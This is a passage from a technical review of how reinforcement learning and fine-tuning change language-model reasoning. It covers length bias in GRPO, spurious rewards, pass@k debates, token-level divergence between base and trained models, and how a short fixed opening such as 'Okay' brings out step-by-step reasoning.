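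In tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, responses at first grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the corrected version, as rewards rose. Once the rewards slowed, responses kept growing under GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO, which reached similar accuracy with much shorter wrong answers. Five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement algorithm, contained the same division by length, so many of the attempts to reproduce R1-Zero probably had the bias too.

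It is less clear that R1-Zero did, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* has no division by length. The bias also makes right answers shorter, whereas R1-Zero's right answers became eight times longer, so it is very unlikely to have been the main cause of that growth.

Responses can also get longer with no benefit. DeepSeek's early attempts with a 7-billion- and a 16-billion-parameter model produced longer responses that tended to be repetitive, and AIME scores did not improve meaningfully.

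### How the starting point changes the apparent gain

The measured gain from reinforcement depends on the score before training, which can vary widely with the prompt. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, on five maths benchmarks. It averaged 0.0% with the R1-Zero template, 26.5% with the template that Qwen's chat models use, and 38.2% with the question alone. Their best reinforced version averaged 51.4%, a gain of about 51, 25 or 13 points, depending on which starting score is used.

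They also reinforced the 1.5-billion-parameter version under each of the three layouts. Its score started at 7.9%, 24.2% or 33.1%, depending on the layout, and reached about 40% in every case when the training questions were suitable. Most of the improvement with the R1-Zero template therefore restored performance that the template had suppressed. This would be expected if reinforcement mainly changed the model's default responses, although the last several percentage points of improvement remain unexplained.

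Reinforcement did much less for Llama-3.2-3B, which had little mathematical ability to restore, raising its score from 3.3% to only 6.8%. When Liu and colleagues first gave the model more pretraining on mathematical text and worked solutions, the reinforced version reached 20.7%.

### Which habits reinforcement amplifies

Outsiders can't inspect the pretraining data of Qwen or DeepSeek models, so it is hard to tell which habits the models had before reinforcement. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cited this study when discussing models that settle on one output format. The pretraining data combined mathematical documents with up to three sets of solved problems. TinyGSM has solutions in simple Python code, OpenMathInstruct1 has code in a different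 layout, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. Each set has a recognisable style, so the researchers could tell which one a response resembled.

The next stage was PPO on GSM8K problems, with a reward only for correct answers. A small model that had seen all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within one pass through the training problems, and most of its accuracy gain came at the same time. In another run, 62% of the model's responses initially followed OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% followed TinyGSM's, but TinyGSM's became dominant, so training doesn't always favor the format that is most common at the start.

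The more accurate format does not always become dominant either. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM-style responses were again more accurate, but the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format and ended up with lower accuracy. The 1-billion-parameter model that had seen all three sets shifted to ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's. Neither outcome would be expected if each format's success rate stayed fixed. In the larger model, solutions in ordinary language may have improved faster with practice, which is one of the routes to dominance in *Physics of RL*.

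Reinforcement can raise accuracy within a single format as well as change the default format, since a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone also improved. Some of that gain could still come from a smaller change of habit, because the model's responses came to follow TinyGSM's conventions more closely, down to the type of quotation mark. But training on GSM8K also helped with harder problems. It raised the MATH500 score of a 1-billion-parameter model that had seen all three sets from 33.4% to 43.8%, which seems to reflect better mathematics more than better formatting.

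#### Habits that predict improvement

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why the same training helps some models more than others. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B both scored low at first, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

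Before reinforcement, Qwen checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits explained why Qwen did better after reinforcement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement. Llama then matched Qwen, even when all the example solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the same habits. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, left Llama's accuracy at 30% to 35%. The improvement therefore came from the content of the steps rather than their length or correctness.

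When Llama had learned all four habits from examples, reinforcement strengthened checking and backtracking, while setting subgoals and working backwards faded. Each of the last two survived if the examples had paired it only with backtracking.

Training on Countdown examples might have taught Llama something about the game itself, so Gandhi and colleagues also continued its pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of general web mathematics, which a language model had selected for these habits and rewritten. Llama again matched Qwen, while training on a comparable set without the habits helped little. The evidence comes from two small models and one game, but it is much stronger than a correlation because the experiments directly changed the training data.

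This result would be expected if reinforcement could only amplify habits a model already had, but also if it built new skill from those habits, so the experiment can't decide between the two. It does show why counting reflective words can mislead. Late in training, Qwen was still checking its attempts, but it had stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and just tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

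#### Rewards that carry no information

A more extreme test removes the link between reward and correctness. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Shao and colleagues showed in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improve substantially even when the rewards are random or favour wrong answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three such rewards. The first is randomly 1 or 0 with equal chance, the second is 1 only for wrong answers, and the third is 1 for matching a wrong answer that the model gives most often.

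A model can't learn which methods work from a random reward. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to training that promoted a useful habit the model already had, writing out its working as program code. Models without such a habit would gain little, which fits the finding that random rewards improved only some models.

Random rewards can change a model even though their upward and downward pushes should cancel out on average, and clipping may be one reason. PPO and GRPO stop pushing on a token once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction in one round of updates, often 20%. A token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can fall past its lower limit of 0.72 but can't reach its upper limit of 1.08, because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping therefore stops some of the downward pushes on it but none of the upward ones, so tokens that are already likely can become more likely.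 *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the model's probabilities are, and makes little use of the rewards as information.

The other explanation is that the model memorized the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points to contamination because test problems had appeared in pretraining, so training might only make their answers easier to recall. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* takes a similar view and looks for the memorized answers inside the network, but it treats every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes much of what it sets out to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that its training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This addresses the concern about contamination for those problems, but not for a benchmark used for testing.

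Under either explanation, the gain came from something already in the model. These results are the clearest case of reinforcement changing what a model usually does without teaching it anything. They show that a higher score from a Qwen maths model is weak evidence of new ability, but they don't show that correct rewards work the same way.

### Does reinforcement add ability?

The usual way to separate ability from tendency here is to compare pass@k before and after training. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

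pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Making written steps the default in the hypothetical model raises its pass@1 from 26% to 74%, but its pass@10 only from 95% to almost 100%. So if reinforcement changes only the default, the reinforced model's lead over the original in pass@k should be large at k = 1 and shrink as k grows.

The pass@k curves of the base and trained models can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 80% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 40%. But with 256 samples per problem, average pass@256 is 96% for the base model and 50% for the trained one, because training has removed the rare responses that solved the second problem.

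In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that reinforced models did better than their base models with few samples per problem, but the base models caught up with many samples and often overtook them. The researchers concluded that the base models could already produce the reinforced models' reasoning paths, and that reinforcement often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Distillation was different because a teacher model can supply methods that the student would not have found.

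Large values of k can overstate a base model's ability. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 uniform random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. This is a reason to check whether the reasoning is valid as well as whether the answer is correct, as Yue and colleagues did on AIME 2024.

The narrowing also seems to depend on how the model is trained. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, pass@64 on GSM8K fell slightly by the end of a normal run. With a penalty ten times larger for moving away from the starting model, pass@64 stayed level and pass@1 ended up about as high as in the normal run. On recent AIME problems, which are much harder than the GSM8K training problems, the 1-billion-parameter models improved in pass@64 but showed little or no gain in pass@1. If training changed only the default response, pass@1 should have improved instead of pass@64.

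#### The case for new ability

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project that continued reinforcement for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. Its developers reported that the trained model had higher pass@k than the base model, including on problems the base model never solved however many samples they drew. If training changed only the model's default responses, those problems should have stayed unsolved.

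*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) turns this into a criterion. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k stays the same or falls, training has mostly shifted probability among solutions the model already had. If the model can now solve problems it could not solve before with the same number of samples, training has moved the boundary of what it can solve. The paper argues that ordinary reinforcement struggles to do this because problems the model never solves produce no useful reward, and it proposes a training curriculum to address this.

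*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement makes a model more reliable at small subtasks it can already do some of the time, and that these combine into solutions that were missing before. For example, if a hypothetical problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently, it solves the whole problem about twice in ten million tries. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it solves the problem 21% of the time. In 256 attempts, the trained model would almost certainly solve the problem at least once, while the base model would almost certainly fail every time, even though training introduced no new kind of step.

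The same example shows a limit of the criterion. A language model gives nearly every possible response some tiny probability, so "unsolvable" always means unsolvable within some number of samples. With enough millions of samples, the base model in the example would succeed too. It still makes more sense to count the better steps as a gain in ability, because a solution that turns up twice in ten million tries is of no practical use, though a strict defender of Yue and colleagues could say that the base model already had the solution. "Change of default" is better kept for cases where the base model already succeeds fairly often once it starts in the right way.

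On that reading, both sides have good evidence. Short runs on Qwen maths models have often changed mostly the default, and longer training or better-chosen problems can go further. It remains unclear where in a response the change happens. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) describes what reinforcement adds, in its subtitle, as "a few decisions the base model would not make". It alters one base model's responses to hard competition problems to see how much of the reinforced model's gain comes from the opening and how much from later tokens.

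## Which words change, and why the first ones matter most

A trained model's response can differ from the base model's in nearly every word even if training changed only a few choices. Once one response opens with "5" and the other with "You", each model is continuing different text, so comparing the finished responses can't show which choices training changed. Researchers instead take one fixed text, usually a response from the trained model, and run both models over it. Both models then have the same preceding tokens at every position, so any difference between their next-token probabilities comes from training.

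The simplest comparison checks whether both models rank the same token first. A finer one compares all the probabilities at once. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which preference training uses as a penalty on whole responses, also works for a single position:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) × log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and P and Q are the two models' probabilities. The result depends on which model comes first, and it is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that P can produce. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each model with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

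JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence ranges from 0, when the two models assign the same probability to every token, to log 2 (about 0.69), when they have no possible token in common. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the base model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If training changes these to 80% and 20%, the JS divergence is about 0.01. A change to 50% and 50% gives 0.10, and a reversal to 10% and 90% gives 0.37.

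When the base model agrees with the trained model late in a response, it is continuing text that the trained model started, and it might not have got that far on its own.

### Chat tuning mostly changes words of style

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, applied this method to models tuned for chat. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat respond to 1,000 requests with greedy decoding, then checked how the base model, Llama-2-7B, ranked each token of the responses. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. Results were similar for two other pairs of models, whose tuned versions had undergone only supervised fine-tuning.

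The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words that introduce a list. The two models usually agreed on factual words. In a response about a dog breed, for example, the base model also ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first. The models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues had based on the success of tuning with 1,000 examples. Ranks are a coarse measure, though, because a token can rise from 30% to 99% probability and rank first both times. A small share of changed tokens can also have a large effect on everything that follows.

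In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) showed how large that effect can be for reasoning. They found that base models tend to give their top token a low probability at the positions where tuned models would choose a different one. On GSM8K, when the base version of Llama-2-70B gave its top token a probability below 10%, the chat version's top token was different more than 90% of the time. So they generated text with a large base model until its top probability fell below 30% or 40%, took the next word from a small tuned model, and then switched back to the base model. The small model produced about 10% of the tokens.

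In one example, 43 children try out for a basketball team, 26 get called back, and the question is how many don't. The base version of Llama-2-70B immediately answered 21. When a smaller chat model supplied "Sure, I'd" at the start and "So, let's" a little later, the base model worked through the problem and reached 17. The prompt included an instruction to give reasoning steps both times, but the base model followed it only when the chat model supplied those words.

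On GSM8K as a whole, the large Llama base model scored 10.0% alone and a 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 25.5%. Together they scored 46.2%, close to the 48.5% of the large chat model. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma base model rose from 6.7% to 74.6% with help from a tuned 2-billion-parameter model, which scored 63.8% alone. Each pair scored higher than either of its models alone, so the small model wasn't simply doing the arithmetic itself.

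### Reinforcement changes few positions, supervised training many more

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement with checkable answers. One, SimpleRL, used GRPO, and the other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster and has no penalty for moving away from the base model. On the reinforced models' own responses to AIME 2024, the JS divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO.

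The way Meng and colleagues computed the divergence could exaggerate these shares. They kept only the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of each model's probability, to match how the models sampled their responses. If both models give the same token more than 70%, only that token is kept for each model and the divergence is zero, even if one model gives it 71% and the other 99%. But when they repeated the calculation with estimates of the full distributions, the changes were still concentrated in a small share of positions.

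They also fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples of reasoning derived from DeepSeek-R1. This changed far more positions than reinforcement did, and the divergence stayed high throughout the response. The two kinds of training used different data, so the comparison is imperfect, but the difference is what one would expect from how they work. Supervised fine-tuning makes its largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns low probability, whereas reinforcement trains on the model's own responses, which consist mostly of tokens that already have high probability.

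Reinforcement also tended to promote tokens that the base model already ranked highly. Where the JS divergence exceeded 0.1, the reinforced model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model. Meng and colleagues caution that these rare promotions may still matter, since the stronger DAPO model had more of them.

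On average, the divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. But individual responses varied a lot, with large differences scattered throughout. The changed tokens included reasoning terms and ordinary function words, while numerals and operators mostly stayed the same. The word alone didn't determine whether a position changed. For example, "the" was one of the most frequent tokens at changed positions, but most of its occurrences were at positions that had hardly changed.

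#### Distilled models differ at the start of every sentence

*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* argues that reasoning is less superficial than chat style. As evidence, it compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with small Qwen models without reasoning training. The share of positions where the large and small models' top tokens differed fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. The share fell and stayed low when an ordinary instruction-tuned model was compared with its base model.

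The models disagreed most at the start of each sentence, where the distilled model often wrote "wait", "perhaps" or "let". The disagreement rate was about 40% there and fell to about 15% within a few tokens. The small models had only 1.5 billion parameters, which could account for some of the gap, but a distilled reasoning model of the same size agreed with the large one much more. This suggests that training mattered more than size.

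Sentence openings accounted for enough of the difference to be useful in practice. When the large model wrote the first few tokens of a sentence and a weaker model finished it, the pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on four benchmarks.

### Swapping a few tokens between models

To test whether the few positions that change cause the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues had the base model and the reinforced model write one response together. The base model wrote most of it, but the reinforced model chose the token wherever the JS divergence passed a threshold. They then swapped the two models' roles. The table shows the results on AIME 2024.

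| Main writer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens swapped | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 3.9% (38 per response) | 8.2 | over 25 |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 5.0% (29 per response) | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| Base model | DAPO | 7.8% (280 per response) | 8.2 | over 44 |
| DAPO | Base model | 10.1% (173 per response) | 44.8 | under 8.5 |

About 4% of the tokens were enough to give the base model all of SimpleRL's gain, and reversing a similar share removed it. These counts leave out cases where both models chose the same token. With those included, the reinforced model chose 7.6% of the tokens in the first row.

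Accuracy changed gradually as the number of permitted swaps increased, so the gain didn't depend on a single token. Even so, the first few swaps had a measurable effect. A reader would often consider the two models' token choices interchangeable, yet the responses that followed them differed in accuracy.

The effect of replacing the reinforced model's tokens is harder to interpret than the effect of adding them to the base model's responses. On AIME 2025, putting base-model tokens into SimpleRL's responses cut accuracy from 12.7% to below 4%, less than the base model's own 5.3%. Some of the drop may therefore come from mixing two models, not only from losing what reinforcement had added. But mixing doesn't always hurt, since 13 tokens per response from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy on the same test to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own.

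Changing only 4% of tokens can also have a large effect. Small improvements at many points multiply, as in the hypothetical 30-step problem, so sparse changes could still lead to solutions that the base model would almost never find. The base model also couldn't have placed the swaps, because finding the right positions required the reinforced model.

### When two tokens are enough

For Olmo-3-7B, the change can be much smaller. In the prefilling experiment by Wang and colleagues, two tokens were enough to match the reinforced version's score on MATH500. One is a period and a blank line, and the other is "Okay". The period is there because the prompt ends without one, so the model usually completes the last sentence before it responds.

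Wang and colleagues started by observing that, among the base model's ordinary responses, half of the correct ones opened with the period and blank line, compared with 14% of the incorrect ones. Responses with this opening were right 72% of the time, compared with 25% for those that opened with a period and a single line break. The most common word after that single line break was "Answer".

In one problem, 834 students, two thirds of a school, take music, and the model has to find how many students the school has. When its response was fixed to open with "Answer", the model gave an incorrect total of 1,002 in a five-token response. When the opening was "Okay", it restated the problem, worked through the fraction and reached the correct total of 1,251 in 335 tokens. The prompt was the same each time and asked the model to solve the problem step by step. Even with that request, the first few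 tokens largely determined whether the model answered directly or reasoned explicitly.

#### Finding an opening without an answer key

The search for good openings used 30 training problems and no correct answers. It first collected the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the base model was most likely to write. For each opening, the model then wrote 16 responses to each problem, and Wang and colleagues measured how far the final answers agreed, using entropy:

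H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of responses that give answer a. The entropy is 0 bits if all 16 responses agree and 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers. The search excluded openings that often led to no answer, then picked the one with the lowest average entropy. The average was 0.44 bits for "Okay" after a blank line, compared with 1.46 bits when the model chose its own opening.

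Low entropy doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. It was still a good guide here. When the researchers scored 500 openings against the correct answers, the one they had chosen for its low entropy came eighth, 1.1 percentage points behind the best.

It also beat GEPA, a more elaborate method that uses a second language model and the correct answers to improve prompts. GEPA's opening for Olmo, "Let's analyze the problem carefully", scored 67%. Ten openings made of random tokens scored only 27% to 47%, even though five of them began with the same helpful blank line.

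For Qwen3-14B, another base model, the search produced "Alright" followed by a comma. The table compares each model's accuracy with no fixed opening, with the opening found by the search, and after reinforcement. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Test | Olmo base | Olmo, fixed opening | Olmo reinforced | Qwen base | Qwen, fixed opening | Qwen reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
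| MATH500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

The fixed opening matches reinforcement on MATH500 for both models, but the reinforced Olmo model stays well ahead on the much harder AIME problems. On MATH500, the base model already had a 94.0% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 samples (pass@16). The opening added only 1.4 points, so it mainly made solutions the model could already produce more common. On AIME 2024, pass@16 was 51.9% for the base model, 56.6% with the fixed opening and 68.6% after reinforcement. These figures are uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, but they suggest that reinforcement helped Olmo on hard problems in ways the opening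 alone didn't.

#### What reinforcement does to the opening

Reinforcement makes good openings more common, as expected given how much they help. Wang and colleagues trained both base models with GRPO for 300 steps. The probability that Olmo would open with a blank line and "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65. The probability that Qwen3-14B would open with "Alright" and a comma rose from 0.04 to 0.58.

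They also measured the KL divergence between the base and reinforced models at each token position. It peaked at the first two tokens and was small after that, whichever model had written the text. Most of the change was therefore in p(opening | prompt), the first factor of a response's probability, and little of it was in how the model continued.

A further experiment separated the two factors by letting one model start each Olmo response and the other finish it.

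| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7 |
| Base model | Reinforced model | 43.7 |
| Reinforced model | Reinforced model | 75.1 |
| Reinforced model | Base model | 77.7 |

The base model did as well as the reinforced one when given the reinforced model's opening. The second row is weaker evidence because the experiment counted everything up to the first blank line, plus two more tokens, as the opening. A short response with no blank line would count entirely as opening, leaving the reinforced model nothing to improve. The last row doesn't have this problem. It is also the more important of the two because it shows that the gain on this test didn't require reinforcement's changes to the continuation.

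Wang and colleagues also ran reinforcement with the good opening already in place. Before any training, the fixed opening gave Olmo the accuracy that ordinary reinforcement needed about 100 steps to reach, and training then added little. This fits the two-strategy model of reinforcement, in which training can improve much less when the better strategy is already the usual one.

#### Is it only that the responses get longer?

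Several controls count against length as the explanation for the gain from "Okay", even though "Okay" leads to longer responses and more written steps allow more computation. When Wang and colleagues cut every response off at the same number of tokens and graded what remained, responses that opened with "Okay" were more accurate at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards. These responses reached the reinforced model's accuracy with about half the tokens.

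Spending the extra tokens on more attempts was also much less efficient. Without a fixed opening, Olmo needed a majority vote over nine responses to match a single response that opened with "Okay", and those nine responses used 6.7 times as many tokens.

The openings also led to different kinds of response, as the table shows. The last column gives the share of responses with a phrase such as "let me check" or "verify".

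| Fixed opening | Accuracy on MATH500 (%) | Median tokens | Responses with checking phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 740 | 49 |
| "Okay" | 76.9 | 1,488 | 97 |
| "To" | 56.7 | 368 | 5 |
| "Answer" | 17.2 | 5 | 1 |
| "Problem" | 6.3 | 722 | 16 |

Responses that opened with "To" were half as long as those with no fixed opening, yet more accurate. They typically read like a textbook solution, with "First" and "Next" and almost no checking. Responses that opened with "Problem" restated the task and listed steps that the model often never carried out. So an opening can produce text that looks like reasoning without the calculation, and counting responses with written steps would not distinguish steps the model carried out from steps it only listed.

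### How a word becomes a reasoning cue

Most of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data open with "Okay", so the model may have learned that such text follows the word, even though the word's meaning has nothing to do with checking one's work. Wang and colleagues tested this by editing the data and retraining the model.

They started from Olmo-3-7B at the end of ordinary pretraining and mid-trained it on 10 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. One run used the original data. Another used data in which "chicken" had replaced every "okay". A third also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a set of short questions and answers, to give "okay" a new association. The three runs were otherwise the same. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, with each word placed after a blank line.

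| Fixed opening | Original data | "Okay" replaced by "chicken" | "Okay" also used to label questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| "Okay" | 31.9 | 38.3 | 0.2 |
| "Chicken" | 2.4 | 37.2 | 40.1 |
| "Hmm" | 30.4 | 37.5 | 40.2 |

The model trained on the original data tended to write about chicken nuggets when its response had to open with "Chicken", whatever the problem. After the replacement, the model wrote "Chicken, so I need to" and then solved the problem almost as accurately as with "Okay". It still treated chickens as birds or food when completing ordinary sentences about them. In a full-length run on 100 billion tokens, accuracy after "Chicken" was 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the model trained on unedited data.

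"Okay" still improved accuracy after it was removed from the mid-training data, possibly because it already did so at the end of pretraining. But the model wrote it far less often. After a blank line, the probability of "Okay" fell from about 0.15 to about one in two million. Training can therefore make a model much less likely to open with a word without removing the word's effect on what follows. Only the third dataset, which gave "Okay" a competing use, destroyed that effect, and the model then followed the word with an unrelated question.

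"Hmm" opens only 13 of the 148,607 traces, yet it worked about as well as "Okay", so a word doesn't have to open many traces to bring out reasoning. The model may have learned to associate "Hmm" with reasoning from traces where it appears later, or from ordinary writing, where it often comes before someone thinks aloud, but the experiment doesn't show which.

It is also unclear why accuracy without a fixed opening rose after the edits, from 13.8% to 23.3% and 26.7%. The edited models opened with "To" more often and wrote more worked solutions, which could explain the rise, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

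They repeated the experiment on SmolLM3-3B, a smaller open model, where reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of the training tokens. Replacing "Okay" with "Chicken" at the start of the traces raised accuracy after "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%. When they increased the share of traces to 10%, the same edit raised it from 1.4% to 25.8%. In this model, the surrounding text mattered as much as the word. After they gave "Okay" its competing use, accuracy was 2.4% when the word followed a blank line but 25.0% when it followed the marker that opens a reasoning passage, which the training data still paired with reasoning.

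#### "Think duck duck goose"

The same kind of edit works on instructions in the prompt. Wang and colleagues replaced every "step by step" in the mid-training data with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, and retrained Olmo. They then put either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt and let the model choose its own opening.

With the original data, "Think duck duck goose" scored 6.4% on MATH500 and "Think step by step" scored 12.2%. With the edited data, they scored 16.5% and 14.9%, close enough to count as equal. On GSM8K, the score rose from 4.2% to 18.8% with the nonsense instruction and from 9.5% to 16.0% with the normal one. These results show that an arbitrary phrase can come to act as a reasoning instruction. Because the scores are low and come from a short training run, they don't show how strong the effect would be in a finished model.

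In early prompting experiments, Kojima and colleagues found that phrases encouraging reasoning raised accuracy and that "Abrakadabra!" did little. This could be because the model needs to understand the request, but the edited data suggest that "Abrakadabra!" may have failed because it had never appeared alongside worked reasoning. The two explanations overlap, since a phrase that means "show your steps" tends to appear next to steps.

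### Why the cue has to come early

To test whether an opening matters because it comes first or only because it contains a useful word, Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo's responses. Accuracy was 38% with no insertion. It rose to between 69% and 71% when "Okay" began the first or second paragraph, but fell to between 23% and 30% when it began any paragraph from the third to the sixth.

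One plausible reason the first tokens matter most is that every later token depends on them, and the model has little other text of its own to go by when it chooses the next ones. By the third paragraph, a response has often taken another form, such as a bare answer followed by unrelated text. An "Okay" at that point is only a small part of the text that influences what the model writes next.

Later words can still influence a model trained on long reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues made their distilled s1 model reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This may have worked because s1's training examples often resumed reasoning after such a word, so "Wait" had become a cue to keep reasoning.

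### Where openings matter less

Wang and colleagues found no opening that brought out reasoning in the base model Llama-3.1-8B. With the same prompt they used for Olmo, 94% of its responses contained no answer that the grader could identify, and no opening they tried raised accuracy above 2%. With four worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy was 18.7%, and every fixed opening they tested lowered it. Llama's pretraining may not have paired any common opening with sustained reasoning, which would fit the small gains that Liu and colleagues got from applying reinforcement learning to another Llama model.

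Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little for a different reason. It already wrote out solutions and scored 63.3% without help. The best openings added two or three points, and "Okay" lowered the score slightly. An opening can help much only if the model has a better kind of response available and doesn't already use it.

The models that benefited most, Olmo and SmolLM3, were both trained on synthetic reasoning traces that repeatedly open with the same few words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the effect unusually strong. The effect may become more common as developers increasingly add such traces before reinforcement. However, these results are weak evidence about base models from before 2024.

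The default that reinforcement produces can depend on the prompt used in training. A reinforced version of Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% on MATH500 with its training prompt, but 54.3% with another prompt that also asked for step-by-step reasoning and laid out the problem differently. Starting the response with the blank line and "Okay" raised the second score to 92.4%. The model could still solve the problems under the new prompt, but it no longer started its responses in the way that led it to do so.

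Openings affect other behaviour too, including whether a model refuses a request.

The gain from reinforcement sometimes depends on many tokens, not mainly the first two. In the swapping experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, it built up over dozens of choices for SimpleRL and hundreds for DAPO. The runs by Wang and colleagues were short, with 300 steps and a limit of 4,096 tokens per training response. They also began from base models that could already reason well after the right opening. In a longer run, or one that starts from a model with a better default, the improvement may have to come from later in the response.

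All of these runs also applied reinforcement directly to a base model. Commercial models usually go through several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement, which may add abilities that no opening would bring out in a base model. The opening improves finished models little. It raised the MATH500 score of the released instruction-tuned version of Olmo-3-7B from 92.1% to 93.7% and made no difference to the reasoning version, which scored over 96% with or without it.

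## Evidence from inside the model: probes, steering and weight changes

Two models can produce the same word through different computations, so comparing their text can't fully show what training changed inside them. Researchers look for those changes in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and in its weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

### Reading activations and changing them

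At each layer, a transformer computes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Qwen3-14B, for example, has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from the numbers in a model's hidden states. For example, suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, which averaged (1, 3) just before the model wrote a subtraction and (3, 1) just before an addition. A probe that subtracts the first number from the second would get 2 for subtraction and −2 for addition, so the sign would identify the operation. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes real probes that read whether a step in a GSM8K solution adds, subtracts or multiplies. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it.

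Steering can test whether a direction affects what the model does. Researchers often take the difference between two average states and add this steering vector to the hidden state while the model runs. For example, if the average state is (3, 1) when a model adds and (1, 3) when it subtracts, the steering vector is (1, 3) − (3, 1) = (−2, 2), and adding it to (3, 1) gives (1, 3). If the model then subtracts where it would have added, the direction can cause subtraction, though the model may not normally rely on it. Adding any large vector can also disrupt a model, so a good experiment includes random vectors of the same size.

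A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary. If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the autoencoder can write the state (4, 4) as 4 × (1, 1), with only one feature active. Researchers guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most, then test the guess by steering the model with that feature.

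#### How a perfect probe can mislead

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B that distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive questions with 100% accuracy. But each type of question came from its own dataset, so the probe could have been distinguishing the datasets instead. The abductive questions, for instance, had two answer options while the others had four.

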